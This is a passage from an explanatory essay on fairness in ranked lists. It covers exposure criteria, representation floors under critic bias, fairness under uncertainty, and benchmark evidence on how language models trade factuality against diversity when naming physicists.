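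Because each user sees only one answer, a policy can give the groups equal exposure without showing any user both groups. It could show half its users an all-A list and the other half an all-B list. The method in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) avoids this by choosing at random only among lists that meet the representation floors. In the six-candidate example, both alternating orders meet a floor of half for each group in the top two, four and six places, and together they still give the groups equal exposure over time.

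### When nobody has drawn up a pool

The criteria fit "best of" lists less well than they fit hiring sites. All six applicants appear on the employer's page, so the only question is their order. In a list of the ten best novelists, the more important question is who gets on it. The formulas can handle this by giving every place after the tenth an exposure of zero, but applying them still requires knowing who the candidates were.

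A list of ten drawn from the pool of 80 A authors and 20 B authors has a total exposure of 4.54. Equal average exposure would give B a fifth of this, or 0.91, which is almost exactly what the second and tenth places provide together. Equal group exposure is therefore a form of mirroring that uses the pool as the reference distribution and gives more weight to higher places. If 60 forgotten B authors are rediscovered, the pool becomes 80 and 80, and B is due half the exposure. If someone instead adds 100 obscure A authors, B is due a tenth, roughly one name in fourth place. Neither change provides evidence about who wrote the best books, and a language model has no list of candidates that would show which pool is right.

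Researchers also have to decide which groups to compare. According to the survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), studies of exposure in language-model recommenders focus especially on popular and little-known items. A list could treat those two groups evenly and still leave out most of the world's literature.

The size of any gap in exposure depends on how people read. Diaz and colleagues model a reader who continues from each name to the next with a fixed probability, which they set at one half in their experiments. The table shows the merit-sorted list of six under different reading habits.

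| How people read the list | A's exposure relative to B's |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads all six names | Equal |
| Attention falls as 1/log₂(1 + j) | 1.8 times |
| Half the remaining readers stop after each name | 8 times |
| Everyone looks only at the first name | B gets none |

Evidence from other kinds of list suggests that position affects which items people choose, but doesn't show how large the effect is in a chat. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people favoured items by their position even when the order was random, and did so more than AI agents. In *Qilin* (2025), a dataset of search and recommendation sessions in an app, clicks fell faster with position in search results than in recommendations. When the app also gave a direct answer, people clicked on fewer items, mostly near the top. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and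 Favorite Lists* (2026) found that, on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance of someone marking an item as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first and sixteenth places. This order wasn't random, so the items near the top may simply have been better.

Ten names in a chat take a few seconds to read. If most people read them all, order hardly matters, and the exposure criteria depend only on which ten names appear. But if someone asks for a single name, as in the audit question "Who is the greatest writer?", that name gets all the exposure. The exposure criteria matter most in this case, and a system can meet them only by varying the name across many answers.

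Merit-proportional exposure also requires merit scores, which a "best of" list can only take from acclaim. If critics undervalued B's authors, exposure in proportion to their scores preserves the undervaluation. Biega and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested giving everyone equal attention where a ranking is probably biased and nobody can confidently correct it.

### Who has a claim to a place?

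Fair-ranking research began with people who need something from the list, such as a job or a booking. Singh and Joachims contrast job candidates with library books, which they doubt have strong rights against a reader trying to find one. Zehlike and colleagues likewise argue in their survey that fairness applies mainly when the data describe people. Whether a list ranks Jane Austen second or sixth makes no difference to her. Her publishers may sell more copies if she ranks higher, but that is a poor reason to call her a greater novelist.

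Living creators have a stronger claim. A request for the best local estate agents, or for experts to interview about a flood, can lead directly to paid work, and the people on the list are competing for it. Their total exposure over many answers matters most to them, so fairness added up over time suits them well. But exposure only roughly measures what they gain. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) tries to distribute income fairly instead, and *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that fair exposure doesn't reliably keep people on a matching platform. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review, argues more broadly that methods in this field often ignore delayed effects and real-world impact.

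The claim is weaker when the question covers all of history. Living novelists could benefit from exposure in a way Tolstoy can't, but a list that replaced him for that reason would no longer answer the question. They have a better case for exposure when someone asks for the best novelists working today.

What a claimant is owed also depends on which idea of fairness is applied. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) borrows four from the economics of distribution: prior rights, compensation for unequal burdens, reward for contribution, and fitness, which gives a good to whoever can make the most of it. Merit-proportional exposure is a kind of reward, while a representation floor is often justified as compensation. But a list of great authors can't compensate anyone for lost opportunity, because people who never got to write can't appear on it.

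Readers have a claim on the list whether the writers on it are alive or dead, because they asked the question and want good books. Singh and Joachims distinguish fairness, which gives rights to the items in a ranking, from diversity, which serves the user. The reader's own interest can therefore justify a varied list, regardless of what the writers deserve. Diaz and colleagues add that always promoting the same items out of several equally relevant ones can make people's experiences more alike and distort their idea of who produces such work. If two dozen novelists have an equally good case for the last place on a list, readers as a whole lose nothing when different people see different names there. But an individual reader doesn't benefit from names that appear only in other people's answers.

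A group may also have a claim based on its standing, even if none of its members gains financially. Ekstrand and colleagues discuss image searches for "CEO" that return too many white men. Women and people of colour who aren't looking for work as chief executives lose no income from this, but the pictures can reinforce a stereotype. Averaging over answers may not be enough, because a page of men shown to one user doesn't become harmless when another user gets a page of women. A minimum level of representation in every answer therefore fits this claim better than equal expected exposure.

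It is unclear how far the comparison applies to "best of" lists. Users may reasonably take a page of images as a sample of real chief executives, but a list of the greatest novelists isn't a sample. The evidence Singh and Joachims cite for an effect on people's beliefs comes from image searches for occupations, not literary lists. The claim is therefore weak as a criticism of any one list of ten, which can leave out a group by chance, but much stronger when lists on many subjects leave out the same group.

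## When does correcting for bias make a list more accurate?

A list is *accurate* if it contains the works with the most true merit. If critics undervalued some authors, a list based on acclaim omits some books that are better than ones it includes, and correcting it helps readers as well as those authors. If the critics were right, the same correction replaces good books with worse ones. Since nobody can observe merit, any argument for or against correction depends on an assumption about how merit relates to acclaim.

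### Two assumptions about the record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguished three things that people often confuse: the quality a decision should depend on, the measurements of that quality, and the decision itself. In university admissions, these might be ability, exam scores and offers. For a list of novelists, they are merit, acclaim and a place on the list.

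They then described two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely match the quality, so a gap in acclaim between groups A and B reflects a gap in merit. Under "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution of merit, so a gap in acclaim is measurement error. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives arrests as an example of such error. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group will have a worse record even if its members offend no more often.

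Friedler and colleagues proved that each worldview supports a different kind of fairness. Treating people with similar scores alike is fair to individuals if the scores are accurate. Giving groups similar results avoids discrimination if the groups are equal, but it is unfair to a group that really has more merit. Even with perfect scores, limiting a list to ten authors creates some unfairness, because the tenth and eleventh may be almost equal and only one gets in.

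Criteria for fair ranking divide the same way, and Zehlike and colleagues classify the methods in their survey by worldview. Sorting by acclaim and giving exposure in proportion to scored merit both take the scores at face value. Groups are treated as equal when they get equal exposure or when each group's share of the list must at least match its share of the pool.

"Equal" can also refer to everyone in two groups or only to their published authors. Someone may believe that women and men are born with the same talent and still doubt that the women who published in a given year wrote equally good books, because they had less schooling. If only exceptional women managed to publish, their books could instead have been better than the men's. A floor set at a group's share of the published authors depends on equality among those authors, which doesn't follow from equality at birth.

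### Six authors and a floor

In a small example, critics judge three A authors correctly but credit three B authors with only 80% of their merit.

| Author | True merit | Merit as critics see it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 95 | 95 |
| B1 | 92 | 73.6 |
| A2 | 88 | 88 |
| B2 | 84 | 67.2 |
| A3 | 80 | 80 |
| B3 | 78 | 62.4 |

The three authors the critics score highest are A1, A2 and A3, whose true merit totals 263. If the list must include at least one B author, B1 replaces A3 and the total rises to 275, the highest possible. The rule makes the list more accurate even though the person applying it still believes the critics' scores.

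Now suppose the critics were right all along, so B1's merit really is 73.6. Replacing A3 then costs 6.4 points. If p is the probability that the critics were biased, the rule pays on average when

12p > 6.4(1 − p)

which means when p is above 6.4/18.4, or about 35 percent. Nobody has to prove bias to justify the rule. A bias that is less likely than not can be enough, because the possible gain is almost twice the possible loss.

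The threshold depends on the size of the suspected bias. If the critics scored B authors at 0.9 of their true merit, B1's score of 73.6 would correspond to a true merit of about 81.8, and including B1 would gain only 1.8 points. The rule would then raise the expected total only if the chance of bias were above 78 percent. At a factor of 0.92 or more, it could never raise the total. A stricter floor of two B authors also does worse here. If the critics were biased, the total is 271, which is more than the 263 with no B authors but less than the 275 with one. If the critics were right, the stricter floor lowers the total by 27.2.

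Someone could instead raise every B author's score by dividing it by an assumed factor. Dividing by 0.8 restores the true merits, and any factor between about 0.77 and 0.92 gives the right three names. But a factor of 0.6 puts all three B authors on the list, for a total of 254, which is worse than no correction. A rule that the list must include at least one B author can be applied without estimating the factor.

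### When a floor raises merit

The six merits alternate between the groups, which makes the rule look better than it is. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when the rule helps in general. They were studying the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. It requires a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate.

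In their model, both groups draw their merit from the same distribution, a power law:

P(merit ≥ t) = t^−(1 + δ), for t ≥ 1

When δ is small, a few people far exceed the rest, as in citations or book sales. The judges see each B candidate's merit multiplied by a factor below 1. If the judges' top k includes nobody from B, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked A candidate on the list with the B candidate they rank highest.

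This swap happens only when B's best candidate looked worse than the last A candidate on the list, which is some evidence against the B candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore compared the two candidates' expected merits given that the judges had preferred A. They found an exact threshold that depends on the strength of the bias, the relative size of the groups, δ and the length of the list. The table, calculated from their model for a very large pool with δ = 1, gives the factor below which requiring one B author raises expected merit.

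| Pool | List of two | List of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of A and B authors | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Four A authors for every B author | Never | 0.78 |

In the list of two drawn from the unequal pool, the rule fails even if the critics see no merit in B's work. A is so much larger that its second-best author is, on average, exactly as good as B's best. In the list of ten, the B author has to beat only A's tenth-best, which is much easier. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that if the rule helps with a list of one length, it also helps with a longer one.

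Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to whole rankings by setting floors, which are minimum numbers of places for the underrated group, at successive points down the list. They first proved that some set of floors always restores the best order, however strong the bias. For the six authors, the floors are one B author in the first two places, two in the first four and three in all six. But finding the right floors this way requires knowing the true merits.

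Their second result avoids this if merit has the same distribution in both groups. B's expected share of any true top k then equals its share of the pool, whatever the shape of the distribution, and its members are on average evenly spaced down the list. In the pool of 80 and 20, the first B author comes at about place 4.8 on average. A floor set at B's share of the pool therefore roughly approximates the true ranking. Celis and colleagues proved that, when merits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor recovers nearly all the merit lost to bias as the list gets longer. The right floor does not depend on how strong the bias is.

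Luck matters in a list as short as ten. Suppose merits in the pool of 100 are evenly spread and the critics' bias keeps every B author out. The list's expected merit is then 9.32, compared with 9.46 for the true top ten. Requiring two B authors raises it to 9.41, which recovers about two thirds of the loss. On average, the bias makes two of the ten names wrong, but it lowers expected merit by only 1.4 percent because the A authors who take B authors' places are nearly as good. A reader would hardly notice the difference in quality. If merits instead followed a power law with δ = 1, leaving out a fifth of a large pool would lower the list's expected merit by about 11 percent. Correction therefore helps readers most in fields where a few works are far better than the rest.

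Celis and colleagues also ran simulations with the scores of 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They treated the scores as true merit, simulated bias by cutting women's scores to a half or a quarter, and ranked 100 students out of 1,000. Setting a floor on the number of women ranked, up to their share of the pool, raised total merit. When there was no bias, moderate floors reduced it only slightly. Simulations with citation counts gave similar results. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, these tests show that a floor can undo this kind of bias, but not that real judges have it.

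In another simulation, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability and adjusted women's scores until the two averages matched. Floors between 11 and 19.4 percent raised average merit, and 15 percent raised it most, even though women were about a quarter of the candidates. This is probably because men's scores were more spread out, which puts more men at both extremes. A proportional floor on a list of the greatest is therefore justified only if the groups are alike at the very top, not just on average.

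*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a hiring study, likewise found that a quota can improve long-term results, measured by true values, when the signals are biased. Adjusting the quota to the size of the bias increased the gain considerably, so knowing the size helps even where a quota works without it.

The model also assumes that everyone in a group suffers the same bias. A floor keeps the critics' order within B, so it promotes B's most acclaimed author, who may be the best connected rather than the best. Celis and colleagues allow for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups by multiplying the factors. With a factor of 0.8 for each group, critics would see only 0.64 of the merit of an author in both. The places reserved by a floor for women alone could then go mostly to women from rich countries.

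### When merit is uncertain

Using a bias factor of 0.8 still means assuming that critics judge merit accurately apart from one systematic error, but they often have little evidence to go on. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) gives the example of two job applicants with grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The first is only slightly more likely to be the better candidate, but a fixed ranking puts that applicant ahead every time.

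They propose placing each candidate in the top k as often as that candidate is likely to belong there. A policy is φ-fair (φ is the Greek letter phi) if, for every candidate x and every k,

P(the policy puts x in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the top k)

The policy is fully fair at φ = 1 and has no fairness constraint at φ = 0. Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing under uncertainty, is one way to achieve full fairness. The program draws a possible merit for each candidate from the range the evidence allows, sorts the candidates by these draws, and draws again for the next answer.

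Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the critics saw only 0.8 of the merit of the three B authors in the example. Maximising expected merit would always leave B1 out, because 20 percent is below the 35 percent threshold. The fair policy includes B1 in a fifth of answers, which lowers expected merit by about half a point out of 263. If the chance of bias is 50 percent, maximising expected merit always leaves A3 out, while the fair policy gives B1 and A3 the place equally often. Under the fair policy, an author from either group whom the evidence slightly disfavours therefore still appears in some answers.

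Singh and colleagues tested the approach on film ratings and on a system that recommended papers to people attending a computer-science conference in 2020. In both cases, high levels of fairness made the results only slightly less useful to users. Their theoretical example shows that the loss can also be very large. One majority candidate is known to have a merit of 1. Of, say, 50 minority candidates, one has slightly more merit and the rest have none, but nobody can tell which is which. The fair policy never picks the majority candidate and picks each minority candidate equally often, so 98 percent of the time it picks someone with no merit.

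Singh and colleagues see this as an incentive to identify the good candidate. That makes sense for an employer who will recruit again, but a reader who wanted one good novel still gets a bad recommendation. Better information would help both. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) models structured interviews and interviewer training alongside floors as remedies for biased selection. The nearest equivalent for a literary list is for critics to read neglected authors.

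A program can also have less information about one group than another. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine 12,000 applicants for 500 university places. The program has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has so little information about the 2,000 minority applicants that it gives each of them a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are right on average, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But staff who read the applications in order of probability will fill all 500 places before they reach any minority applicants.

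At every point in the list, Rastogi and Joachims's solution, *Equal-Opportunity Ranking*, includes the same fraction of the qualified people expected in each group. About 84 of the 500 places would then go to the minority. Staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 556, because most of the minority applications they read would come from unqualified people.

This method depends on someone checking each candidate. Rastogi and Joachims assume that reviewers can tell whether an applicant is qualified and have no bias. A journalist who asks for 20 possible experts and then phones them comes close to this, and can reasonably want some less-documented names. Someone who asks for the ten greatest novelists usually accepts the list without checking it. The method also requires the probabilities to be right on average within each group, so it handles missing information but not critics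 who consistently underrate a group.

### Books that nobody wrote

These methods all rearrange existing works. They can correct recognition bias, but they can't add works that were never made, such as those missing in Nochlin's example of a Picasso born a girl. The pool of 80 A authors and 20 B authors shows what happens when someone confuses the two problems.

Suppose first that the gap comes entirely from lost opportunity. Only 20 people from B ever wrote, they wrote as well as the A authors did, and critics judged everyone fairly. If at least half the list must come from B because half the population does, the list has to take five of its ten authors from those 20, which means going further down the ranking of a small group. Now suppose instead that 60 more B authors wrote equally good books that dropped out of the record and are later found. The table gives the expected total merit of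 each list of ten, with merits again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| List of ten | Expected total merit |
|---|---|
| Ten A authors | 9.32 |
| Eight A authors and two B authors | 9.41 |
| Five of each, with only 20 B authors to choose from | 9.10 |
| Five of each, after the rediscovery of 60 B authors | 9.63 |

The floor of half gives the best list in the table if the missing books exist and someone finds them. If they never existed, it gives a worse list than leaving out every B author. The improvement comes from rediscovering good books, and a model cannot add those by reordering names it already has.

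Even with recognition bias, a group's share of the record isn't always the right floor for its share of the list. Suppose the record contains 80 authors from A and 20 from B, but 80 people from B wrote and critics admitted only the best 20. Those 20 would be much better than the average A author, and about five of the true top ten would come from B. A floor of two, matching B's share of the record, would then be too low.

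Friedler and colleagues mention a second reading of "we're all equal" that seems to offer a way to correct for lost opportunity. On this reading, which uses the same mathematics, the groups may differ in achievement, but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as poor local schools. A university can act on this view because it admits people for what they may still do and can teach them what their schools didn't. But a list of the greatest novels ranks finished books. Someone could define merit as achievement relative to obstacles, which would rank a writer higher for achieving a great deal with little help. It would be reasonable to ask for that list, but it would be different from a list of the greatest novels.

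### How large is the bias?

The main objection to correction is that nobody knows the bias factor for novels, or for most other things people ask models to rank. People can therefore choose whichever factor produces the list they prefer, assuming 0.6 if they want more B authors or 1 if they want fewer.

The historical record alone cannot show how large the bias is. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the size of the bias from past hiring decisions, but their method assumes that merit has the same distribution in both groups. The estimate is therefore zero when each group's share of hires matches its share of applicants. Someone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the estimate.

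The *outcome test*, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, looks at what happens after selection. If critics demanded more of B authors, those who only just succeeded should turn out better than the A authors who only just succeeded. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected gap in true merit at the cut-off as

gap = λd + (1 − λ)(B's average merit − A's average merit)

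Here d is the extra score that B authors need to pass, and λ is the reliability of the scores, or how much they reflect merit instead of chance. With a reliability of 0.5 and a d of 10 points, groups with equal average merit would show a gap of 5 points. But if B's average merit is 10 points lower, the gap is zero despite the bias. An unbiased process would also show a gap of 5 points if B's average were 10 points higher. For books, the test would compare how later readers judge authors who barely got into print, and it would fail if those readers shared the earlier critics' prejudice.

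Blind evaluation is more direct because it changes or hides the name and leaves the work alone. *Reviewer Preferences and Gender Disparities in Aesthetic Judgments* (2022), a study of 57,369 book reviews, describes an experiment in which online instructors disguised their gender. Students gave lower ratings to instructors they believed were women, regardless of the instructors' actual gender.

According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2020), among 15,545 applications to use the Hubble Space Telescope, 23 percent of those led by men succeeded, compared with 19 percent of those led by women. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization yields promising results for reducing gender bias*, found that male reviewers rated women's proposals significantly worse than men's before the telescope's administrators removed identifying details, but not afterwards. Women's success rate also rose.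 This was a comparison over time, so other changes could have contributed.

*Gendered Prices* (Adams, Kräussl and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.9 million auction sales and found that women's paintings sold for 42.1 percent less than men's. This raw difference doesn't measure the size of the bias, so it would be wrong to correct for bias by multiplying every woman's price by 1.73. But the discount was larger in countries with more gender inequality, even when the researchers compared works by the same artist. People who guessed a painter's gender from the picture were right only 50.5 percent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers put invented names on computer-generated paintings. Affluent participants liked a painting less when it had a woman's name, particularly if they visited galleries.

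The closest evidence for novels is much weaker. In a large Dutch survey that used a seven-point scale of how literary a book is, readers rated literary novels by women about half a point lower than those by men. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) gave 48 readers 250-word passages from eight Dutch novels, without the authors' names. The passages by the four men and those by the four women both averaged about 4.5, and the researchers report a smaller gap than in the survey. But among the five novels classed as literary, the two by men averaged 5.05 and the three by women 4.4, a gap no smaller than the survey's. Eight short passages can't show whether the survey's gap came from the names or the books.

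Other experiments found no gender bias to correct. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) reports that reviewers at a computing conference treated papers with a female author no differently when they could see the names. In *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Williams describes a study that changed the investigators' names on real grant proposals and found no meaningful difference by race or gender. The size of a bias in one field and period is therefore poor evidence of its size in another. The discount in the art market also shrank as gender equality increased, so a correction factor estimated for the 1970s could be too large for recent work.

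It isn't safe to rely on a model as the neutral judge either. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models to choose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent when it was correctly labelled as AI-generated, and 64.1 percent when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. The labels concerned human and AI authorship, not gender or race, but like the swapped credentials on research papers, they changed the models' choices while the texts stayed the same.

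The objection therefore succeeds against precise corrections, since no available study justifies multiplying every woman novelist's score by a particular number. It is weaker against a modest floor, which can be justified without knowing the size of the bias, as long as there is a reasonable chance that the bias is large. Leaving the scores alone also assumes a factor, 1, and the evidence from telescopes and paintings shows that this can be wrong.

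Singh and colleagues partly answer the worry about motivated choices. They accept that any assumption about merit involves value judgments, but argue that people should state these openly in the assumed distribution of merit instead of hiding them in adjustments to the ranking. For example, an admissions officer who thinks that tutoring inflates rich applicants' scores should state how likely each level of ability is for a given score and family income. The equivalent for a list might be "critics before 1950 saw between 80% and 100% of the merit in novels by women". A literary historian could dispute that range with evidence from reviews, blind readings or rediscovered books.

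## What is lost and gained when a list is corrected?

A representation floor can raise a list's total merit, but the calculations supporting this assume a pool of real people. A language model asked for a more balanced list has to recall the extra names itself, and it may recall them badly or invent them.

The most detailed test of this is LLMScholarBench, which Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) introduced in *Whose Name Comes Up? II*. They asked 22 models to name leading physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS), then checked the names against the society's records from 1893 to 2020. Twenty of the models answered each of 18 basic prompts twice a day for 31 days, from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, and the other two, both Gemini models, did so for 10 days in October 2025. Software inferred gender and ethnicity from names, so the results describe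 how a list looks to a reader rather than how the people on it identify.

### An all-A list can beat an even one

LLMScholarBench turns parity and diversity into two scores:

Parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|

Diversity = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log k

Here p(g) is group g's share of the real people on the list, q(g) is its share of the reference distribution and k is the number of groups. Parity is 1 minus the total variation distance. Diversity is the list's entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread across groups, divided by the maximum possible entropy. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows them for lists of ten when the reference distribution is 80 percent A and 20 percent B.

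| A and B authors | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

A list with no B authors scores better on parity than an evenly split list because it is two places from the reference, while the even list is three. This effect grows as the reference becomes more lopsided, so a list that leaves a group out scores better the more the profession once excluded that group. If B were only 5 percent of a profession, an all-A list would score 0.95 and an even list 0.55.

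Parity also doesn't distinguish underrepresentation from overrepresentation. A list can go from no B authors to four, twice B's share of the pool, and keep the same score of 0.8. Diversity, unlike parity, doesn't depend on B's share of the pool, so an even split scores highest whether B makes up half of a profession or a hundredth of it.

The benchmark sorts names into female, male and neutral. A list of five female and five male names would score only 0.63 for diversity under its formula, so a gender score of about 0.6 is hard to translate into a share of women.

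### Better-known physicists, more accurate lists

Without any request for balance, the models' average factuality ranged from 63 percent for Qwen3-30B to 93 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. Factuality also depended heavily on who was requested. The table gives averages across the models.

| Request | Factuality | Gender diversity | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists active in the 1950s | 97% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
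| The top 5 | 95% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Senior physicists | 90% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Condensed matter and materials | 90% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The top 100 | 86% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Physics education research | 82% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Early-career physicists | 73% | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The request for early-career physicists didn't mention diversity, but it produced the most diverse lists and also the least factual ones. The models met the condition of a career of ten years or less only 15 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the senior physicists' condition of at least 20 years.

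Physics education research shows a milder version of the same pattern. It is the smallest APS subfield and has the highest share of women, 32 percent. Its low parity score should be interpreted with care, because the formula compares the list with all APS authors rather than with the subfield's authors. If women were 20 percent of all APS authors, a list that matched the subfield perfectly would still lose 0.12 from its parity score.

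The models' lists also varied most for lesser-known physicists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compared each list with the next by dividing the number of names they shared by the number of distinct names across the two. The average was 0.56 for the top 5, 0.28 for the top 100 and 0.13 for early-career physicists. For two lists of equal length, this means about 72, 44 and 23 percent of the names recurred.

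A request that goes beyond a model's knowledge can produce a full list of doubtful names instead of a short list of good ones. Some prompts were for physicists with a scholarly record like that of a politician, such as Emmanuel Macron, who has no record in physics. The models still produced a usable list about half the time when given up to three attempts.

The way names were checked may explain some of the drop in factuality. The APS records end in 2020, so a physicist who first published in 2022 would count as invented, which particularly affects early-career lists. The program also accepted any name that resembled an APS author's. Most APS authors are men, so an invented man's name is probably more likely than an invented woman's to match one by accident, which could exaggerate the difference in factuality between lists of men and lists of women.

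### Asking for balance

Espín-Noboa and Méndez added conditions to the prompt for the lists of 100. In some versions they asked for equal representation by gender or ethnicity, and in others for only one gender, only one ethnic group, or physicists with more or fewer than 1,000 citations. In one version they simply asked for a diverse list.

Asking for gender or ethnic balance raised that kind of diversity but had little effect on other kinds, and it lowered factuality. Asking vaguely for a diverse list also lowered factuality, but reliably improved only gender diversity. The spread over ethnic groups and levels of prominence changed little. A user who wants more physicists from a particular group therefore does better to name the group.

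The gender parity score changed little when the models aimed for balance, but this doesn't mean that the prompt had no effect. The lists may still have had more women on them. As the first table shows, a list that goes from too few B authors to too many can end up as far from the reference as it began.

Factuality was lowest for lists of only women, only people with names perceived as Black, and only people with fewer than 1,000 citations. Asking for only men had little effect on it. This difference suggests that models may recall men more accurately than women, but it isn't a clean test, because lists of physicists are mostly male to begin with and asking for only men changes them very little.

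Some users would get no list, because the extra conditions made refusals more common. One model called a request for scientists with "perceived white names" unethical, and another refused a request for "perceived black names" on the grounds that the request relied on racial stereotypes. The wording probably contributed, and a user who asks for Black physicists without mentioning names might get a different response.

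The clearest gains in parity came from the two Gemini models, but these gains are hard to interpret. The researchers added up each model's parity scores for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations, and requests for diversity raised the total. The citation score divides APS authors into four classes, with about half in the least cited class and 5 percent in the most cited. A list of leading physicists could match that distribution only if about half its members came from the least cited class. A list drawn entirely from the most cited 5 percent would score 0.05. Part of any gain in the total may therefore come from naming less prominent physicists, which is desirable in a representative sample but not in a list of the field's leaders.

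### Searching the web

Web search could reduce the number of invented names by letting a model read about people it doesn't remember. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned it on for the two Gemini models, factuality held steady or rose slightly. About 90 percent of these models' names were already real, so there was little room for improvement. But the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity, and the physicists on them had slightly more similar careers.

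The researchers suggest that search favours people who are visible online, who tend to be senior or based in developed countries. If so, search replaces one biased record with another. Being easy to find also doesn't make someone a good physicist, and earlier studies they cite found no consistent relationship between scholars' online presence and their citations.

Adding search to the request for balance gave more diverse lists than search alone, but less diverse ones than the request alone. It also reduced the number of usable lists and, compared with search alone, lowered factuality. A model that searches for "leading physicists" may find the same prominent people whatever else the prompt asks for. Searching separately for women in each subfield might work better, but the researchers left the searching to the models.

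### More randomness, much the same groups

Another way to get different names is to raise the model's *temperature* setting, which makes its choice of words more random. At temperature T, a model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. At a temperature close to 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

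Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. At higher temperatures, more of the names varied from one list to the next, but gender and ethnic diversity and parity barely changed. For most models, factuality also fell and unusable answers became more common.

The pool of 100 authors suggests one reason. Suppose a model could name any of its 80 A authors and 20 B authors, and each group has the same mix of likely and unlikely names. Raising the temperature changes the names by giving obscure authors in both groups a better chance, but 80 percent of the picks still come from A because the model is drawing on the same pool. If every B author were less likely to be named than every A author, a higher temperature would increase B's share.

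### A better model can improve both scores

None of these changes improved both factuality and parity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that the tension between the two appears structural in their tests and that users can't resolve it through prompts and settings alone.

Their figures for the unmodified models are more encouraging. DeepSeek R1 had a factuality of 91 percent and the highest gender parity of all 22 models, 0.70. Llama 3.3 70B was worse on both, with 85 percent and 0.54. Calculated from the published averages, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.2 across all the models. One model can therefore be better than another at naming real physicists without being less representative, and switching models can achieve what none of the prompts did.

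A larger model won't necessarily help, because some small models in the benchmark were as factual as much larger ones. All 22 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent fewer people. But Li and Shi's 2026 tests showed that many still knew little about working researchers.

### Which losses come from the goal?

The two losses in these experiments have different causes. Anyone who asks for five authors from each group when the pool is 80 percent A has chosen a list that doesn't match the pool. That list would score 0.7 on parity even if the model's information about every author were perfect. Espín-Noboa and Méndez point out that a list of only women can't match a mostly male profession either. The request itself causes these losses of parity, and someone who thinks the pool is the wrong reference won't consider them losses.

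An invented physicist, by contrast, is no use to anyone. Suppose that 95 percent of the A authors a model names are real, but only 70 percent of the B authors are. The expected factuality of a list is then

(A's share × 0.95) + (B's share × 0.70)

A list of eight A authors and two B authors has an expected factuality of 90 percent. Changing it to five of each lowers that to 82.5 percent, an average loss of three quarters of a name. Factuality falls only because the model is less accurate about B authors than about A authors.

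The balanced list still contains more real B authors, an average of 3.5 instead of 1.4. A drop in factuality therefore doesn't prove that the correction failed, at least for a reader who checks every name.

The citation experiment is the strongest evidence that limited knowledge causes much of the loss. Requests for physicists with fewer than 1,000 citations did not specify gender or ethnicity, but they made the lists less factual, much as requests for only women did. Obscurity alone is enough to produce invented names, and this will affect groups with fewer famous members more.

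Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested that knowledge directly. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral the names of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight regions of the world, and asked for each researcher's co-authors without letting the models search the web. Half the researchers came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited. The score was the share of real co-authors whose surnames the model produced, with some allowance for spelling:

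score = co-authors the model named / co-authors in the database

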